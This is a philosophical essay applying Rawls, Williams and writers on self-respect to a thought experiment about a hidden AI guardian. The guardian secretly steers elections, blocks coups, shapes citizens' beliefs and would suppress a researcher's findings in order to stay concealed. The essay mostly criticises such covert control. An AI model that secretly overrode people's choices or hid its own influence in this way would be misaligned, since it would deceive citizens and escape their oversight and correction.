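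But the parallel does not establish that the country is stable. Responsibility for an action depends on what actually led to it, while stability depends partly on what would happen in crises that have not occurred. A sturdy country and a shaky one may both have gone sixty years without needing their guardians. Under Frankfurt's reasoning, both populations deserve full credit for the past, but only the sturdy country can be stable for the right reasons. Stability is more like Jones's reliability, which depends on what he would do on other occasions with Black absent.

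Jones can be responsible without ever hearing of Black, but Rawls wanted citizens' allegiance to be informed. A citizen who supports the constitution because it treats everyone fairly is right about what she supports, but one who supports it because he believes no one could overrule the voters is mistaken, even if the guardian never intervenes. Some philosophers would also object that living under such a power is a form of domination, even if no one uses it.

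Frankfurt's critics have asked how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. Jones might always blush before deciding as Black wishes, but unless the blush guarantees the decision, he could still change his mind. A backstop guardian has the same problem with people who waver. Suppose the general says yes on the telephone but would have called back at dawn to refuse. A guardian that acts at midnight replaces a change of mind that the general would have reached by himself. One that waits until the engines are running leaves more room for citizens' own second thoughts but puts the counting centres at greater risk.

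### Whether citizens' shared reasons are strong enough

Even without a guardian, allegiance to shared principles may not keep a diverse society stable. Hédoin's *In Search of a Stable Consensus* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2023) examines four criticisms of Rawls's solution, all concerning his hope that officials would solve the assurance problem by defending their decisions with public reasons.

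One criticism is that officials' talk of equal liberty doesn't show that they are honest, since an official who plans to break the rules benefits from being believed just as much as an honest one does, and so both will talk this way. Another, from Thrasher and Vallier, is that doubts can spread, and even an honest mistake can set them off. Public reasons may also fail to settle a question, such as where the European Central Bank should set interest rates, or may support both sides, which lets officials pick whichever reasons suit their interests.

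The last criticism concerns common knowledge. Two officials must each be reasonable, know that the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Hédoin reports a formal result by Hun Chung that, however small the fraction of unreasonable people in a population, there is always a version of the game in which the only equilibrium is for both parties to act wrongly.

Hédoin defends Rawls by suggesting that citizens can reason as members of a community. Suppose the electoral court explains a ruling entirely in terms of equal liberty. A member of parliament assumes that her colleagues have heard the explanation too, and she concludes from it that everyone will comply. Because they belong to the same political community, she also assumes that they conclude the same, that they expect her to do so, and so on. This reasoning deals with the problems of cheap talk and common knowledge.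 Hédoin admits that it does not solve the problems of honest mistakes and manipulation, and that people in a very diverse society may not reason alike.

A steering guardian could make this kind of reasoning work in a country where it would otherwise fail. Suppose that for sixty years everyone has complied whenever the court has explained its rulings in public reasons, but on two occasions only because the guardian stopped someone who was about to defy the court. Members of parliament would treat such a ruling as a sure sign that people would comply, and they would have been right every time. They would seem to themselves to belong to the kind of community that Hédoin describes, but their allegiance alone would not be enough to keep the order stable.

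The defence also makes it harder to object to a shaping guardian. Hédoin accepts that public reason, on this account, consists of shared practices that have no deeper justification than their role in making people a community. A shaping guardian is very good at creating such practices. Anyone who accepts Hédoin's solution but rejects the guardian must therefore add a condition about how people may come to share them.

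Hédoin asks how citizens can trust one another to keep to principles they agree on, but citizens may also disagree about the principles. Rawls wrote in 1997 that public reason draws on a family of liberal conceptions of justice, and that his own, justice as fairness, was only one. These conceptions all protect certain basic liberties, give them special priority and guarantee everyone adequate means to use them, but they can differ over how large those means should be. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, Rawls regretted that many readers had taken *Political Liberalism* to be a book about justice as fairness.

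Weithman has since argued that this change requires a weaker idea of stability. If citizens support different liberal conceptions, their society may follow one after this election and another after the next, but it is stable as long as it stays within the family of liberal conceptions. For example, suppose three parties propose guaranteed minimum incomes of 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 crowns a year, while a fourth wants to take the vote from a religious minority. Voters may switch among the first three parties. The society is stable if no one who expects the others to vote for one of these three has sufficient reason to vote for the fourth. Game theorists describe such a set of choices as closed under rational behaviour. Weithman leaves open whether real citizens would have the motives this requires, but suggests that a strong desire to live with others on reciprocal terms would be enough.

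This idea considerably limits what a guardian can do in the name of stability. If it delays trains to help the 14,000-crown party defeat the 12,000-crown party, it cannot claim that the just order was in danger, because the order would have lasted either way. It has taken a side in a disagreement that belonged to the voters. If the fourth party was about to win, the guardian has a better excuse, but then the voters were not keeping their society within the family of liberal conceptions, so the guardian's success would not have made the order stable for the right reasons.

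### Ideology and acceptance that power has produced

A shaping guardian that has finished its work satisfies the requirement that allegiance keep the order stable, and perhaps also the requirement that citizens act from the principles, so the main objection to it must be that their allegiance is not informed. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls hoped that a well-ordered society with full publicity would be free of ideology, in Karl Marx's sense of false consciousness. He distinguished two forms of it, illusions and delusions. People have illusions if surface appearances mislead them, as when workers in a capitalist market see free exchange and miss the exploitation that Marx thought lay beneath it. They have delusions if they hold false beliefs or inhuman values because they could not otherwise play their part in society, and its institutions could not otherwise work.

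The citizens of the steered republic have something like an illusion, because they see the ballots and committees but not the guidance beneath them. A shaping guardian that spreads a false civic faith to keep people loyal produces delusions.

If the guardian spreads only true beliefs, it is less clear that the citizens' thinking is ideological. But Friedrich Engels described ideology in an 1893 letter as thinking whose real motives remain unknown to the thinker. This fits the citizens shaped by the guardian well, since they are mistaken about how they came to care about justice.

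Rawls relied on freedom of thought to counter ideology, because he expected rational inquiry to expose illusions and delusions over time, if anything could. This gives a hidden guardian a reason to interfere with inquiry. A doctoral student might compare sixty years of railway records with election results and notice that trains run late where delays could affect the vote. To stay hidden, the guardian would have to make her data disappear or arrange a better-paid job for her in another field. A backstop guardian that has never acted would leave her much less to find, though it would still have to conceal whatever machines it runs on.

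The philosopher Bernard Williams's critical theory principle applies more directly to shaping. It holds that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same power produced their acceptance. If a king's priests have taught his subjects since childhood that God chose him, he cannot use their devotion to show that he rules rightly. The shaped citizens' devotion to their constitution would not help to justify the power that produced this devotion.

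Williams's principle applies even if the guardian is not part of the government. The guardian's defender could object that the citizens accept the government's authority, while a separate power produced their acceptance. But a ministry of propaganda would not escape the principle by hiring a private company to write its leaflets. The guardian works through the government's schools and keeps the constitution in place, so its influence compromises the citizens' acceptance of both the government and the constitution. The citizens have also never accepted the guardian's own power, since they do not know that it has any.

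Steering can fall under the principle too. Many citizens trust their constitution because it has kept the peace for sixty years. If much of that record is the guardian's work, then the guardian's power has partly produced the trust that helps sustain it, even though nobody has altered the citizens' moral convictions.

### Does all upbringing do the same?

A natural objection is that every society forms its children's convictions without asking them. Parents choose the bedtime stories, and the state requires schools to teach respect for the law. If acceptance produced by power never counts, democracies would seem to fail Williams's principle along with the king. Rawls could not answer that free citizens choose their society, because he described political society as one that people enter only by birth and leave only by death.

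He could answer that, in his account, a public conception of justice educates citizens openly. A girl who rejects the lesson on equal citizenship at fifteen can look up the arguments for it, find others who reject it and join them.

Rawls's remarks on persuasion suggest that he would have objected to a covert version of this education even if all its arguments were good. In 1997 he discussed what he called conjecture, which is arguing from premises that we do not hold but think others do. For example, an atheist might try to show a Muslim neighbour that Islam supports equal liberty. Rawls allowed this as long as the atheist is sincere, explains what she is doing and says that she does not share the premises. A guardian that secretly wrote the same argument into a popular preacher's sermons would break these conditions.

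Openness also gives citizens a reason to trust their own convictions. In the same article, Rawls considered whether religious or philosophical doctrines might secretly distort how a society ranks its political values. He thought people could be confident that these values were not "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes", because institutions are open to view and mistakes in the ranking will come to light. In a shaped society the ranking may be reasonable, but citizens lack this reason to believe that it is.

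Suppose the principles the citizens learned had been bad. In an open society, critics would have some chance of noticing and persuading others. In the shaped society, the citizens would have become just as devoted to the bad principles unless the guardian had noticed the mistake. Their convictions depend on the guardian's judgment when they should depend on the citizens' own. This seems the strongest reason for treating covert shaping differently from ordinary education.

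The difference is one of degree, however, because advertisers and donors in existing democracies also influence opinion without explaining themselves. Rawls complained that large campaign contributions distort public discussion or prevent it. A shaping guardian might well leave people with truer beliefs than a media company would. But Rawls did not think that a democracy influenced by donors in this way was stable for the right reasons. He wanted public deliberation to be free from "the curse of money", and it would not be free if a kinder guardian replaced the donors and still influenced opinion without explaining itself.

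### What if the citizens found out?

The disclosure test is whether citizens would still endorse their order if they learned how it is maintained. Williams tested beliefs in a similar way, by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Neither test makes every unchosen influence a wrong. Most people know that they learned to value fairness from parents and teachers they did not choose, and they still value it.

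Suppose a newspaper publishes the guardian's complete records. If the guardian is a backstop that has never acted, the records contain sixty years of observations and no interventions. Many citizens would be alarmed that it existed and would want a way to switch it off. But they would also learn that they had governed themselves, and few would have a new reason to doubt the constitution, because they had already known nearly everything their allegiance depended on.

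Citizens would react differently to the records of a steering guardian. Depositors would probably not mind that someone had got accurate figures to a journalist. Supporters of the candidate who lost because of the trains would have good reason to reject the result. Members of the religious minority might be grateful that they kept the vote but frightened to learn what nearly happened in the committee.

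Citizens' anger would not show that their sense of justice had been weak. Someone who firmly believes that voters should choose the president will object on principle to a guardian that chose one. She could reject the guardian and still endorse equal liberty and the courts. Even if everyone's convictions were unchanged, an order could also break down after disclosure because people no longer expected one another to comply, as happened to the baker and the miller. The test is therefore what people would endorse on reflection, not whether disclosure would cause unrest.

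The test is hardest to apply to a guardian that shapes its citizens' convictions. A guardian that can make it unthinkable to send soldiers into a counting hall can also raise people who do not mind being shaped. If it had done so, and citizens read the records and concluded that they had been given good convictions by a strange route, their approval would be another conviction it had produced, and Williams's principle would rule it out. Their approval would count for more if the guardian stopped shaping people when the records came out, and they still held the same view after a generation of free argument with critics at home and abroad.

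Nobody can carry out the test without ending the secret, so in practice only the guardian can estimate the result. If it predicts that citizens would reject the order on reflection, it knows that they do not support the order they actually live under. If it predicts that they would approve, it needs some other reason to stay hidden, and it might have one. Generals and judges could become careless if they knew that the guardian would always correct their mistakes, and a foreign power could attack a guardian it had heard of. These reasons might justify keeping the guardian's methods secret, as armies do with their codes, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding its existence.

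## Self-respect and the social conditions that support it

A guardian might also stay hidden to protect the citizens' self-respect, as Susan Calvin guesses the Machines do in Asimov's story. Rawls called self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good". Primary goods are things people need whatever they want to do with their lives, such as liberties, opportunities and income.

In *A Theory of Justice*, self-respect has two aspects. The first is a person's sense of her own value, which includes a secure conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out. The second is confidence in her ability to carry it out, as far as that is within her power. The midwife in the capital has both if she believes that delivering children is a good way to spend forty years and trusts herself to do it well. A person can have one without the other. A skilled colleague may stop believing that the work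 is worth the sleepless nights, and a student who longs to do it may be convinced that she will never manage.

Rawls ranked self-respect highly because the other primary goods are of little use without it. People with money, free time and every legal right may do nothing with them if they feel no aim is worth the effort, and Rawls expected such people to become apathetic and cynical. He thought the parties in the original position would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect.

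People's sense of their own worth depends mainly on having a plan of life that makes good use of their abilities, and on being appreciated by people they esteem in turn. For the first, Rawls relied on his Aristotelian Principle, that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. *The Cardinal Role of Respect and Self-Respect for Rawls’s and Walzer’s Theories* (Knoll, 2017) repeats his example that people who can play both checkers and chess tend to prefer chess. People don't have to be gifted to have self-respect, because what counts as complex depends on the person, and one group that values what they do is normally enough, as a village brass band can be for someone who plays a minor part in it.

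In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls often listed self-respect itself as a primary good. He corrected this in *Justice as Fairness*, which lists the social bases of self-respect rather than the attitude itself. These are the features of basic institutions that people normally need to have a lively sense of their worth and pursue their ends with confidence. His examples include citizens' equal basic rights, the public recognition that they have them, and everyone's endorsement of the difference principle.

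A government cannot distribute the attitude of self-respect the way it distributes votes. It can give two brothers the same rights and the same schooling, and one may still doubt himself all his life. Rawls also wanted to compare citizens' shares of primary goods by publicly visible features of their circumstances, and private doubts are not publicly visible. The distinction between this attitude and its social bases matters for a shaping guardian, which could raise children to feel sure of their own worth under almost any institutions. They might have more self-respect than any free people ever had, but the guardian would not have given them any of its social bases.

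### How public principles support self-respect

Rawls's argument that just principles support self-respect has five steps:

1. People need a sense of their own worth to pursue their aims with any satisfaction.
2. They normally cannot keep it unless other people respect what they do.
3. The principles that citizens publicly uphold express how they regard one another. Under the two principles of justice, they guarantee each other's liberties and accept larger shares only where these also benefit the people who have least.
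4. Each citizen can therefore see that the others take her good into account, and this supports her self-respect.
5. People who respect themselves are more likely to respect others, so the effect reinforces itself and makes cooperation work better.

The third step requires publicity, because a citizen treated fairly by institutions whose principles nobody knew would learn nothing from that treatment about how other people regard her. The step also assumes that citizens themselves uphold the principles. When judges and voters insist that a religious minority keep the vote, they express respect for its members. If the guardian instead protects the vote by making the sponsor of a hostile bill miss a deadline, it expresses only its own regard for the members, and they never learn that it acted.

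Later in the book, Rawls asked what people's status in a just society should rest on. If it rested on income, people would compete for self-respect, because only half of them can be in the richer half and anyone who climbs into it pushes someone else out. Equal citizenship avoids this problem because everyone can have it at once. Rawls concluded that the main basis of self-respect in a just society is the publicly affirmed distribution of basic rights and liberties. Differences in income would then matter less to people's sense of their worth, especially if just institutions kept those differences moderate.

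This gave Rawls a further reason for refusing to trade liberty for wealth. Citizens who accepted less liberty than their neighbours would have a weaker political position, and the law would also publicly establish their inferiority, which Rawls thought would be humiliating. Under a steering guardian, citizens' political position is weaker because they have less control over who governs than they think, but no law ranks them below anyone, and the guardian overrides them all alike. So the argument about status gives people a much stronger reason to refuse an open ruler than to object to a secret one. It even gives the guardian a motive for hiding, since a law that openly gave an AI the last word would rank every citizen below it.

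Rawls knew that unequal societies can protect self-respect too. In a feudal or caste system, people may believe that nature or God has assigned everyone a station and that all stations are equally noble in the eyes of providence. A ploughman who believes this compares himself with other ploughmen and does not feel humiliated by the duke's carriage. Rawls rejected this solution, as he rejected Plato's Noble Lie, because it relies on false or unfounded beliefs.

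### Three supports under each guardian

In *Political Liberalism* Rawls connected the two aspects of self-respect more closely with particular institutions. People's self-confidence depends on having the basic liberties, because these let them develop and use their capacities for a sense of justice and for forming, revising and pursuing a view of what is good in life. Their sense of their own value depends on these liberties being publicly guaranteed and on other citizens supporting that guarantee. It also depends on what Rawls called the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that people have a roughly equal chance of influencing politics whatever their wealth or class. He added that he should have mentioned fair value when he discussed self-respect in *A Theory of Justice*.

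A guardian can separately affect three of these supports: the respect of fellow citizens, equal rights, and the known commitment of others to fair terms. A support is weakened if citizens have less of it than they believe, and counterfeit if they see signs of it but it is absent.

| | Respect of fellow citizens | Equal rights | Known commitment of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backstop guardian that has never acted** | Real | Real | Real |
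| **Backstop guardian that has stopped coups** | Real, except from the plotters | Real, but perhaps only because of the guardian | Weakened, and counterfeit in the plotters' case |
| **Steering guardian** | Mostly real | Weakened, and counterfeit where it decides elections | Counterfeit where it hides ill will |
| **Shaping guardian that has finished its work** | Sincere, but the guardian cultivated it | Real on paper, weakened in use | Sincere, but the guardian cultivated it |

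The minority family who took the bill's failure as a sign of goodwill may have a daughter at school whose self-respect also depends partly on that goodwill. If the committee would have passed the bill without the guardian's intervention, she is relying on goodwill that the committee did not have. Her self-respect might survive learning this, because she would still have her friends, but fewer people would be supporting it.

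Under a shaping guardian, she would have nothing of this kind to discover, because her neighbours would sincerely want her to vote. The guardian instead damages the capacities that Rawls thought self-confidence depends on. He wanted the basic liberties to guarantee the full and informed use of those capacities. A citizen may have complete legal freedom of conscience and use it to arrive at the views that the school readers were designed to produce. She is confident that she can think for herself, but the guardian has interfered with that ability.

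### A campaigner and her reform

Suppose a school cook whose son is deaf spends six years campaigning for a law that would give every newborn a free hearing test. The law needs 101 votes in a parliament of 200, and 60 members support it when she starts. She learns to speak in public, recruits volunteers, and wins over 35 more members, which leaves her six votes short. The night before the vote, a steering guardian gets an accurate but long-overlooked estimate of the law's costs onto the desks of eight wavering members. They read it and change their minds, and the law passes 103 to 97.

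The eight members made up their own minds using true information, so this is about as innocent as steering can be. The cook doesn't know about the estimate. She thinks her speech on the steps of parliament persuaded the eight, and that she has won over 43 members.

The cook's conviction that the campaign was worth six years is still sound, because the hearing tests are good and she helped bring them about. Without her 35 converts, the guardian's eight would have left the law far short of a majority. Much of her confidence in her abilities is also justified, since she can organise volunteers and change people's minds. She is wrong only in thinking that her efforts were enough. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes the second aspect of Rawlsian self-respect as "realistic confidence" in one's ability to carry out one's intentions. Rawls did not use the word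 "realistic" in his definition, but if it belongs there, part of her confidence does not count as self-respect.

The mistake can also harm her. Encouraged by the result, she leaves her job and borrows against her house to campaign for a much harder reform of disability pensions. The guardian has no interest in pensions, and this time she loses. If she had better understood what she achieved the first time, she might have chosen a smaller target or found more allies.

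Luck can also mislead people about their abilities. If eight members had come across the estimate by accident, the cook would have been just as mistaken. But accidents tend to help a campaigner on some occasions and hinder her on others, so a long record of success is reasonably good evidence of ability. A guardian, by contrast, helps the causes it approves of. The longer the cook campaigns for such causes, the more her record reflects the guardian's opinions, and the less she can learn from it about herself.

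A campaigner whom the guardian opposes may be worse off. Suppose a postman has won over 104 members to a plan for electing judges. The guardian thinks elected judges would endanger the constitution, so it arranges for six of his supporters to lose interest. The plan fails with 98 votes, and he blames his stammer and his badly written leaflets. Rawls distinguished regret, which people can feel at the loss of almost any good, from shame, which they feel when something injures their self-respect. The postman has reason to regret the result, but he feels ashamed, and he may never campaign again. His loss of confidence is a harm that he feels, though he is wrong about its cause.

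### What Rawls meant by self-respect

The cook keeps some kinds of self-respect more securely than others, and philosophers disagree about which kind Rawls had in mind. He used "self-respect" and "self-esteem" as synonyms in *A Theory of Justice*, and many critics think this hid a serious mistake. Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, explains their criticism and then answers it. Rawls seems to mean a person's belief that her plans are valuable when he explains why self-respect is a primary good, but her recognition that she is an equal citizen when he explains how just institutions support it. People can have either without the other. A concert pianist may be devoted to her music in a country where women cannot vote, and a man with every civil right may think his life's work was worthless. If Rawls meant different things in the two places, he has not shown that his principles provide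 the good that people need.

Many of the critics rely on the distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect that Stephen Darwall drew in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls* (Crego 2022) explains it in detail. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, above all that he is a person, so everyone is owed it equally. Appraisal respect is a favourable judgment of someone's character or achievements, and people can deserve more or less of it. People can take both attitudes towards themselves. A tenant who lets his landlord read his letters without complaint may lack recognition self-respect, while a tenant who complains may still lack appraisal self-respect because he has a low opinion of his own honesty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) draws the same distinction, and the thesis *Self-Respect and Justice*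 attributes difficulties in Rawls's theory to his failure to draw it.

Darwall thought that Rawls's idea of self-respect was close to appraisal self-respect, and many others have agreed. But a just society cannot guarantee people a high opinion of their own achievements. As Crego points out, someone who wants to be the greatest violinist of all time but cannot play the easiest tunes will probably lack appraisal self-respect under any constitution. Other readers therefore think Rawls must have meant recognition self-respect, which equal rights can plausibly support.

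Crego's own view is that Rawls's idea includes both of these and a third attitude, "value-confidence", which is confidence that one's chosen plan of life is valuable. A lawyer may know that she is a person with rights and be good at her job, yet wonder whether the law was worth choosing. Crego thinks a complete loss of value-confidence can weaken recognition self-respect, because someone who doubts every choice she makes may come to doubt that she is capable of choosing at all.

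These distinctions show where the cook is mistaken. She overrates her political skill, but her value-confidence is well founded. Her recognition self-respect is harder to judge. Darwall thought that people show they lack it when they do not react to violations of their rights, and citizens under a steering guardian never protest when it overrides their votes. But they are silent because they do not know about the overrides, not because they are servile. The cook would be furious if she found out that someone had fixed an election.

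Eyal (2005), in *'Perhaps the most important primary good'*, concludes that Rawls would distribute the social bases of self-respect by a covert principle that ranks above his two famous ones. Under this principle, each basis must be equal for everyone and, as a second priority, as large as possible. Knoll replies that the principle is not covert, since Rawls stated openly that the bases should be equal unless an unequal distribution benefits everyone. However, the principle Rawls stated allows exceptions that Eyal's does not.

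Eyal's larger criticism in *‘Perhaps the most important primary good’* is that Rawls confused self-respect with confidence in one's particular plans and capacities, and that correcting the confusion would force him to accept objectionable and illiberal politics. A guardian is an extreme example of how a concern for confidence could go wrong. If justice required everyone to have equal confidence in their plans, a steering guardian could arrange a few extra successes for timid people and a few setbacks for bold ones, so that the postman won some votes he should have lost and the cook lost some she should have won. Rawls could object that justice concerns the social bases of self-respect and not the attitude itself, so it doesn't permit anyone to adjust people's confidence one by one.

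### Whether a contribution matters

Stark defends Rawls by giving self-respect a single meaning throughout, the belief that the activities by which one contributes to social cooperation matter. She thinks it would be odd to define self-respect as valuing one's own ends, because a chef who has made cooking one of his ends already values cooking. But people can easily fail to value their contribution. A chef who cares only about coaching football may think that his work in the kitchen does not matter, and Stark thinks this would make it harder for him to pursue his ends.

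He does not have to believe that cooking is better than other work, or even especially important. If he later joined a monastery, he would have to admit that contemplation contributes less to society than policing does, but he could still respect himself. For Stark, a contribution matters because it is what the person has to offer.

This reading fits Rawls's view of how institutions support self-respect. A cleaner may infer from her low pay that other people think her work hardly counts, and the difference principle limits that effect. Stark thinks Rawls's main purpose is to protect people at the bottom of the labour market. She also thinks he treats self-respect as good in itself, so institutions wrong the cleaner if they encourage her to think that her work does not matter, even if she keeps pursuing her plans. Stark admits that her interpretation departs significantly from what Rawls wrote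 and needs more argument. *Self-Respect in the Just Society* (Penny 2015) also reconstructs and defends Rawls's account, so the critics have not settled the question.

On Stark's reading, a hidden guardian does little harm to most people's self-respect. The cleaner's and the midwife's work matters whether or not an AI is watching the army. The cook's campaign mattered too, since the law would have failed without her. But if the guardian had already decided that newborns would get their hearing tests, and would have found another 35 votes had she stayed at home, the law would have passed without her. Stark allows that a contribution need not be significant, but she also describes people with self-respect as believing that theirs is not dispensable. A guardian that settles every important political outcome would make everyone's political contribution dispensable, though nobody would have reason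 to feel that it was.

Rawls's view of work changed in a way that supports Stark's emphasis on contribution. *A Theory of Justice* had emphasized equal liberties and the associations people belong to as the supports for self-respect, and Marxists had long complained that it neglected work. But Jeffrey Moriarty points out that in the 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that lacking the opportunity for meaningful work destroys citizens' self-respect, and that society should be the employer of last resort. Rawls repeated the claim in 1999. Moriarty gives some reasons to think that the later Rawls was right.

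If so, a guardian could harm people by making their jobs pointless without their knowledge. For example, an office of twelve people might look for forged recordings during elections. If the guardian blocks each forgery before it reaches them, they find almost nothing and conclude that their vigilance has deterred forgers. They have salaries, colleagues and a sense of purpose, but their work does none of the good they think it does. A backstop guardian would let them do their job and act only if they were about to miss something that could bring down the constitution.

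Rawls's claims about what supports self-respect are partly psychological, and he defended them with general observations rather than measurements. Some critics think he underestimated the importance of money. Knoll agrees that self-respect depends to a considerable extent on income, and cites Michael Walzer's discussion of studies by the sociologist Lee Rainwater, according to which money buys membership in industrial societies. A father who cannot afford a birthday present may keep his daughter away from a classmate's party, even if he has equal standing under the constitution. Rawls conceded that people's sense of their worth might depend to some extent on their income and position. The more it depends on these, the more a guardian could support self-respect by preventing recessions, and the less it would damage self-respect by interfering with elections.

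### The guardian's defence

A defender of the guardian can build a good case from these materials. The midwife gets most of her self-respect from the mothers she has helped and the colleagues who ask for her on difficult nights. Their appreciation is real and does not depend on who broke up the coups. Rawls thought that belonging to one group that values what one does is normally enough for self-respect, as long as citizens also respect one another in public life, as they do in the guarded country. The guardian is not a citizen and claims no honours, so it does not lower anyone's standing relative to anyone else. It may even protect the midwife's self-respect, since a coup could have brought in a government that despised people like her.

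This defence works very well for a backstop guardian that has never acted. It works fairly well for a steering guardian that confines itself to forged recordings and bank runs, although it cannot restore the postman's confidence or give the schoolgirl the support that her country's parliament only seemed to offer. Someone defending a shaping guardian has to say that respect is worth just as much when a third party has secretly cultivated it. Many people would accept this about their friends' good manners, which the friends learned from their parents, but would find it harder to accept about their own belief that their lives are worthwhile.

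The defence is weakest on equal citizenship, the support for self-respect that Rawls considered most important. He did not rely on personal appreciation alone, because some people, unlike the midwife, get little admiration at work or at home. He thought equal citizenship could support their self-respect, and equal citizenship includes a fair share of political influence. The midwife's neighbours sincerely regard her as their political equal, but their respect cannot replace the influence that all of them lost when the guardian delayed the trains.

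## Harm to self-respect that is never discovered

Suppose the midwife dies at eighty-three without learning about the trains. She voted in every election of her adult life, and she believed to the end that she and her neighbours governed their country. If self-respect is a feeling supported by a person's beliefs about herself, then a guardian that keeps its secret perfectly has not damaged hers, even though it took some influence that she never missed.

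Some philosophers would say that a citizen who never discovers the guardian has lost nothing that matters to her, because nothing can harm a person without affecting her experience. Others would reply that self-respect can be strong but badly founded, and that the secret removes part of its foundation. A follower of Rawls might instead say the loss lies in the country's institutions, whatever anyone feels about them.

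### The experience requirement

According to the experience requirement, something can benefit or harm a being only if it changes what her experiences are like. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends this requirement and a comparative idea of harm, on which an event harms someone if it makes her worse off in some respect, over her life as a whole, than she would have been without it.

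Under the requirement, a harm counts even if people do not know about it or its cause, so the postman's misplaced shame is a harm. People can also be wrong about their own feelings. Bramble cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a husband who sincerely denies being angry about the washing-up, although his wife can see the anger in his face. A guardian might therefore make people slightly more anxious without anyone noticing, and this would also count as a harm.

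The midwife's case is different if her days would have felt the same had the trains run on time, because then the guardian did not harm her by delaying them. If the guardian also prevented a coup that would have closed her clinic, it made her life better.

Many people, including Bramble, find it intuitive that something which never touches a person's experience cannot harm her. Others do not, so Bramble offers them an argument:

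1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so even after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm people after they die.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

Bramble supports the second premise with the examples of Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who lived with loneliness, illness and the knowledge that hardly anyone valued their work. Both became very famous after they died. If that fame could benefit them, their lives would be less unfortunate than we thought, but most of us still find their lives sad. On the first premise, Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive if harm does not have to reach her experience.

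Neither premise is secure. Fame might have benefited van Gogh a little without making up for years of misery. Bramble replies that we would need a principled reason to think such benefits are always slight. One possible reason is that people usually care more about health and company than about what happens after their death. Someone could also reject the first premise by holding that only events during a person's life matter to her. When the guardian fixed an election in the midwife's forty-fifth year, it overrode a living voter who was trying to choose a president. They could think this was bad for her and still deny that fixing an election the year after her death would be.

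### Feeling and warrant

The second reply depends on the idea of warranted self-respect, which rests on true beliefs about one's standing and achievements. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* separates the psychological question of how much self-respect people feel from the ethical question of how much they are warranted in feeling, and criticises Rawls for not separating them enough. The article mainly defends public funding for the arts. It argues that a country's great achievements give all its citizens some warrant for self-respect, and that this warrant depends on whether the achievements are real, not on whether people believe in them.

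One of these achievements is a working liberal democracy, which requires great self-restraint from officials and ordinary people. According to the article, every generally law-abiding citizen can take warranted pride in it. If the midwife's country had a backstop guardian that never acted, her pride in her compatriots' restraint would be well founded. Under a steering guardian, some of that restraint never happened. The officers were ready to seize power, and the sponsor of the bill against the religious minority only missed a deadline.

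A defender of the guardian could draw some support from two examples in the same article. People in Canterbury take pride in a cathedral they did not build, and people in northern Pakistan take pride in mountains that nobody built. The midwife might likewise be proud of living in a peaceful country, whoever produced the peace. But she actually admires how her neighbours behaved, so she is crediting them with something they did not produce.

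The guardian can also leave people with less self-respect than is warranted. The postman won over a majority of parliament, and if he knew this, he would have good reason to think better of himself.

A guardian's steering leaves some of a person's grounds for self-respect intact. Clucas (2020), in *Understanding self-respect and its relationship to self-esteem*, found that self-respect contributed to self-esteem separately from people's sense of competence or what others thought of them. The results link self-respect to morally principled conduct. The cook, who campaigned for hearing tests, never lied to a voter or abandoned a volunteer. She would be right to respect herself for that, even though eight of the votes came from the guardian.

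Whether the cook's mistake matters to her self-respect also depends on what self-respect is. Stark (2020), in *Self-respect*, distinguishes a subjective view from an objective one. On the subjective view, people respect themselves as long as they value themselves by their own standards, so the cook's self-respect is intact if she is satisfied with herself. On the objective view, certain attitudes or actions show self-respect whatever the person's standards are. A critic who holds this view could still say that the cook lacks self-respect, but would have to explain why an honest mistake about eight votes shows that.

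### What Schemmel and Hill support

The political philosopher Christian Schemmel and the moral philosopher Thomas Hill both hold that self-respect is more than feeling good about oneself. Neither claims that a secret like the guardian's would make self-respect unwarranted, and their accounts only partly support that conclusion.

Schemmel (2018), in *Real Self-Respect and its Social Bases*, describes self-respect as a capacity for self-orientation that holds up under adversity. He rejects the view that it depends on continuous just recognition from others. The social bases of self-respect are the motivational and epistemic resources people need to develop and keep this capacity. Schemmel (2023), in *On Egalitarian Pluralism and the Fragility of Self-Respect*, adds that appropriate self-respect includes a firm conviction that one is the moral equal of others and therefore entitled to equal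 social and political standing.

The midwife has this conviction, and it is true. When the guardian overrides her vote, it denies her something she is entitled to, but she is still entitled to it. Schemmel also denies that every injustice threatens self-respect. Insults can leave a resilient person's self-respect intact, and she will protest if she notices them. The midwife would also protest if she knew about the guardian.

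Other parts of Schemmel's account count against some guardians. He holds that unjust relations threaten self-respect if they bar people's "epistemic access to correct convictions", and gives racist and sexist ideologies as examples. A shaping guardian that taught citizens they were unfit to govern themselves would block that access. One that taught them they were equals would give them the correct conviction but hide how they came to hold it.

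A different problem is that self-respect may not be robust. In *Egalitarian Relations, Unequal Distributions, and Functioning Self-Respect*, a reply to Schemmel, Floris (2023) points out that a person can have a high degree of self-respect that she would lose at the first injustice. Floris imagines Katie, a company director whose colleagues ignore her at board meetings. Katie may keep her confidence but become less able to withstand further slights from her husband. Too much secret help could have a similar effect on a campaigner like the cook, who might feel as sure of herself as ever but be unable to cope with an ordinary defeat.

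This is the best argument that a guardian can damage self-respect itself before anyone feels anything. Self-respect can be fragile before a failure exposes it, just as a bridge can be weak before a lorry breaks it. But the argument relies on a guess about psychology, since early success makes some people fragile and others resilient. It also gives the guardian no reason to confess, because the guardian could protect people's resilience by letting them fail more often.

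In *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973), Hill asks what is wrong with servility if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. Hill's answer, summarised in *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), is that people can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings, because they either are unaware of their equal status or value it too little. One of Hill's examples is a wife who defers too much to her husband.

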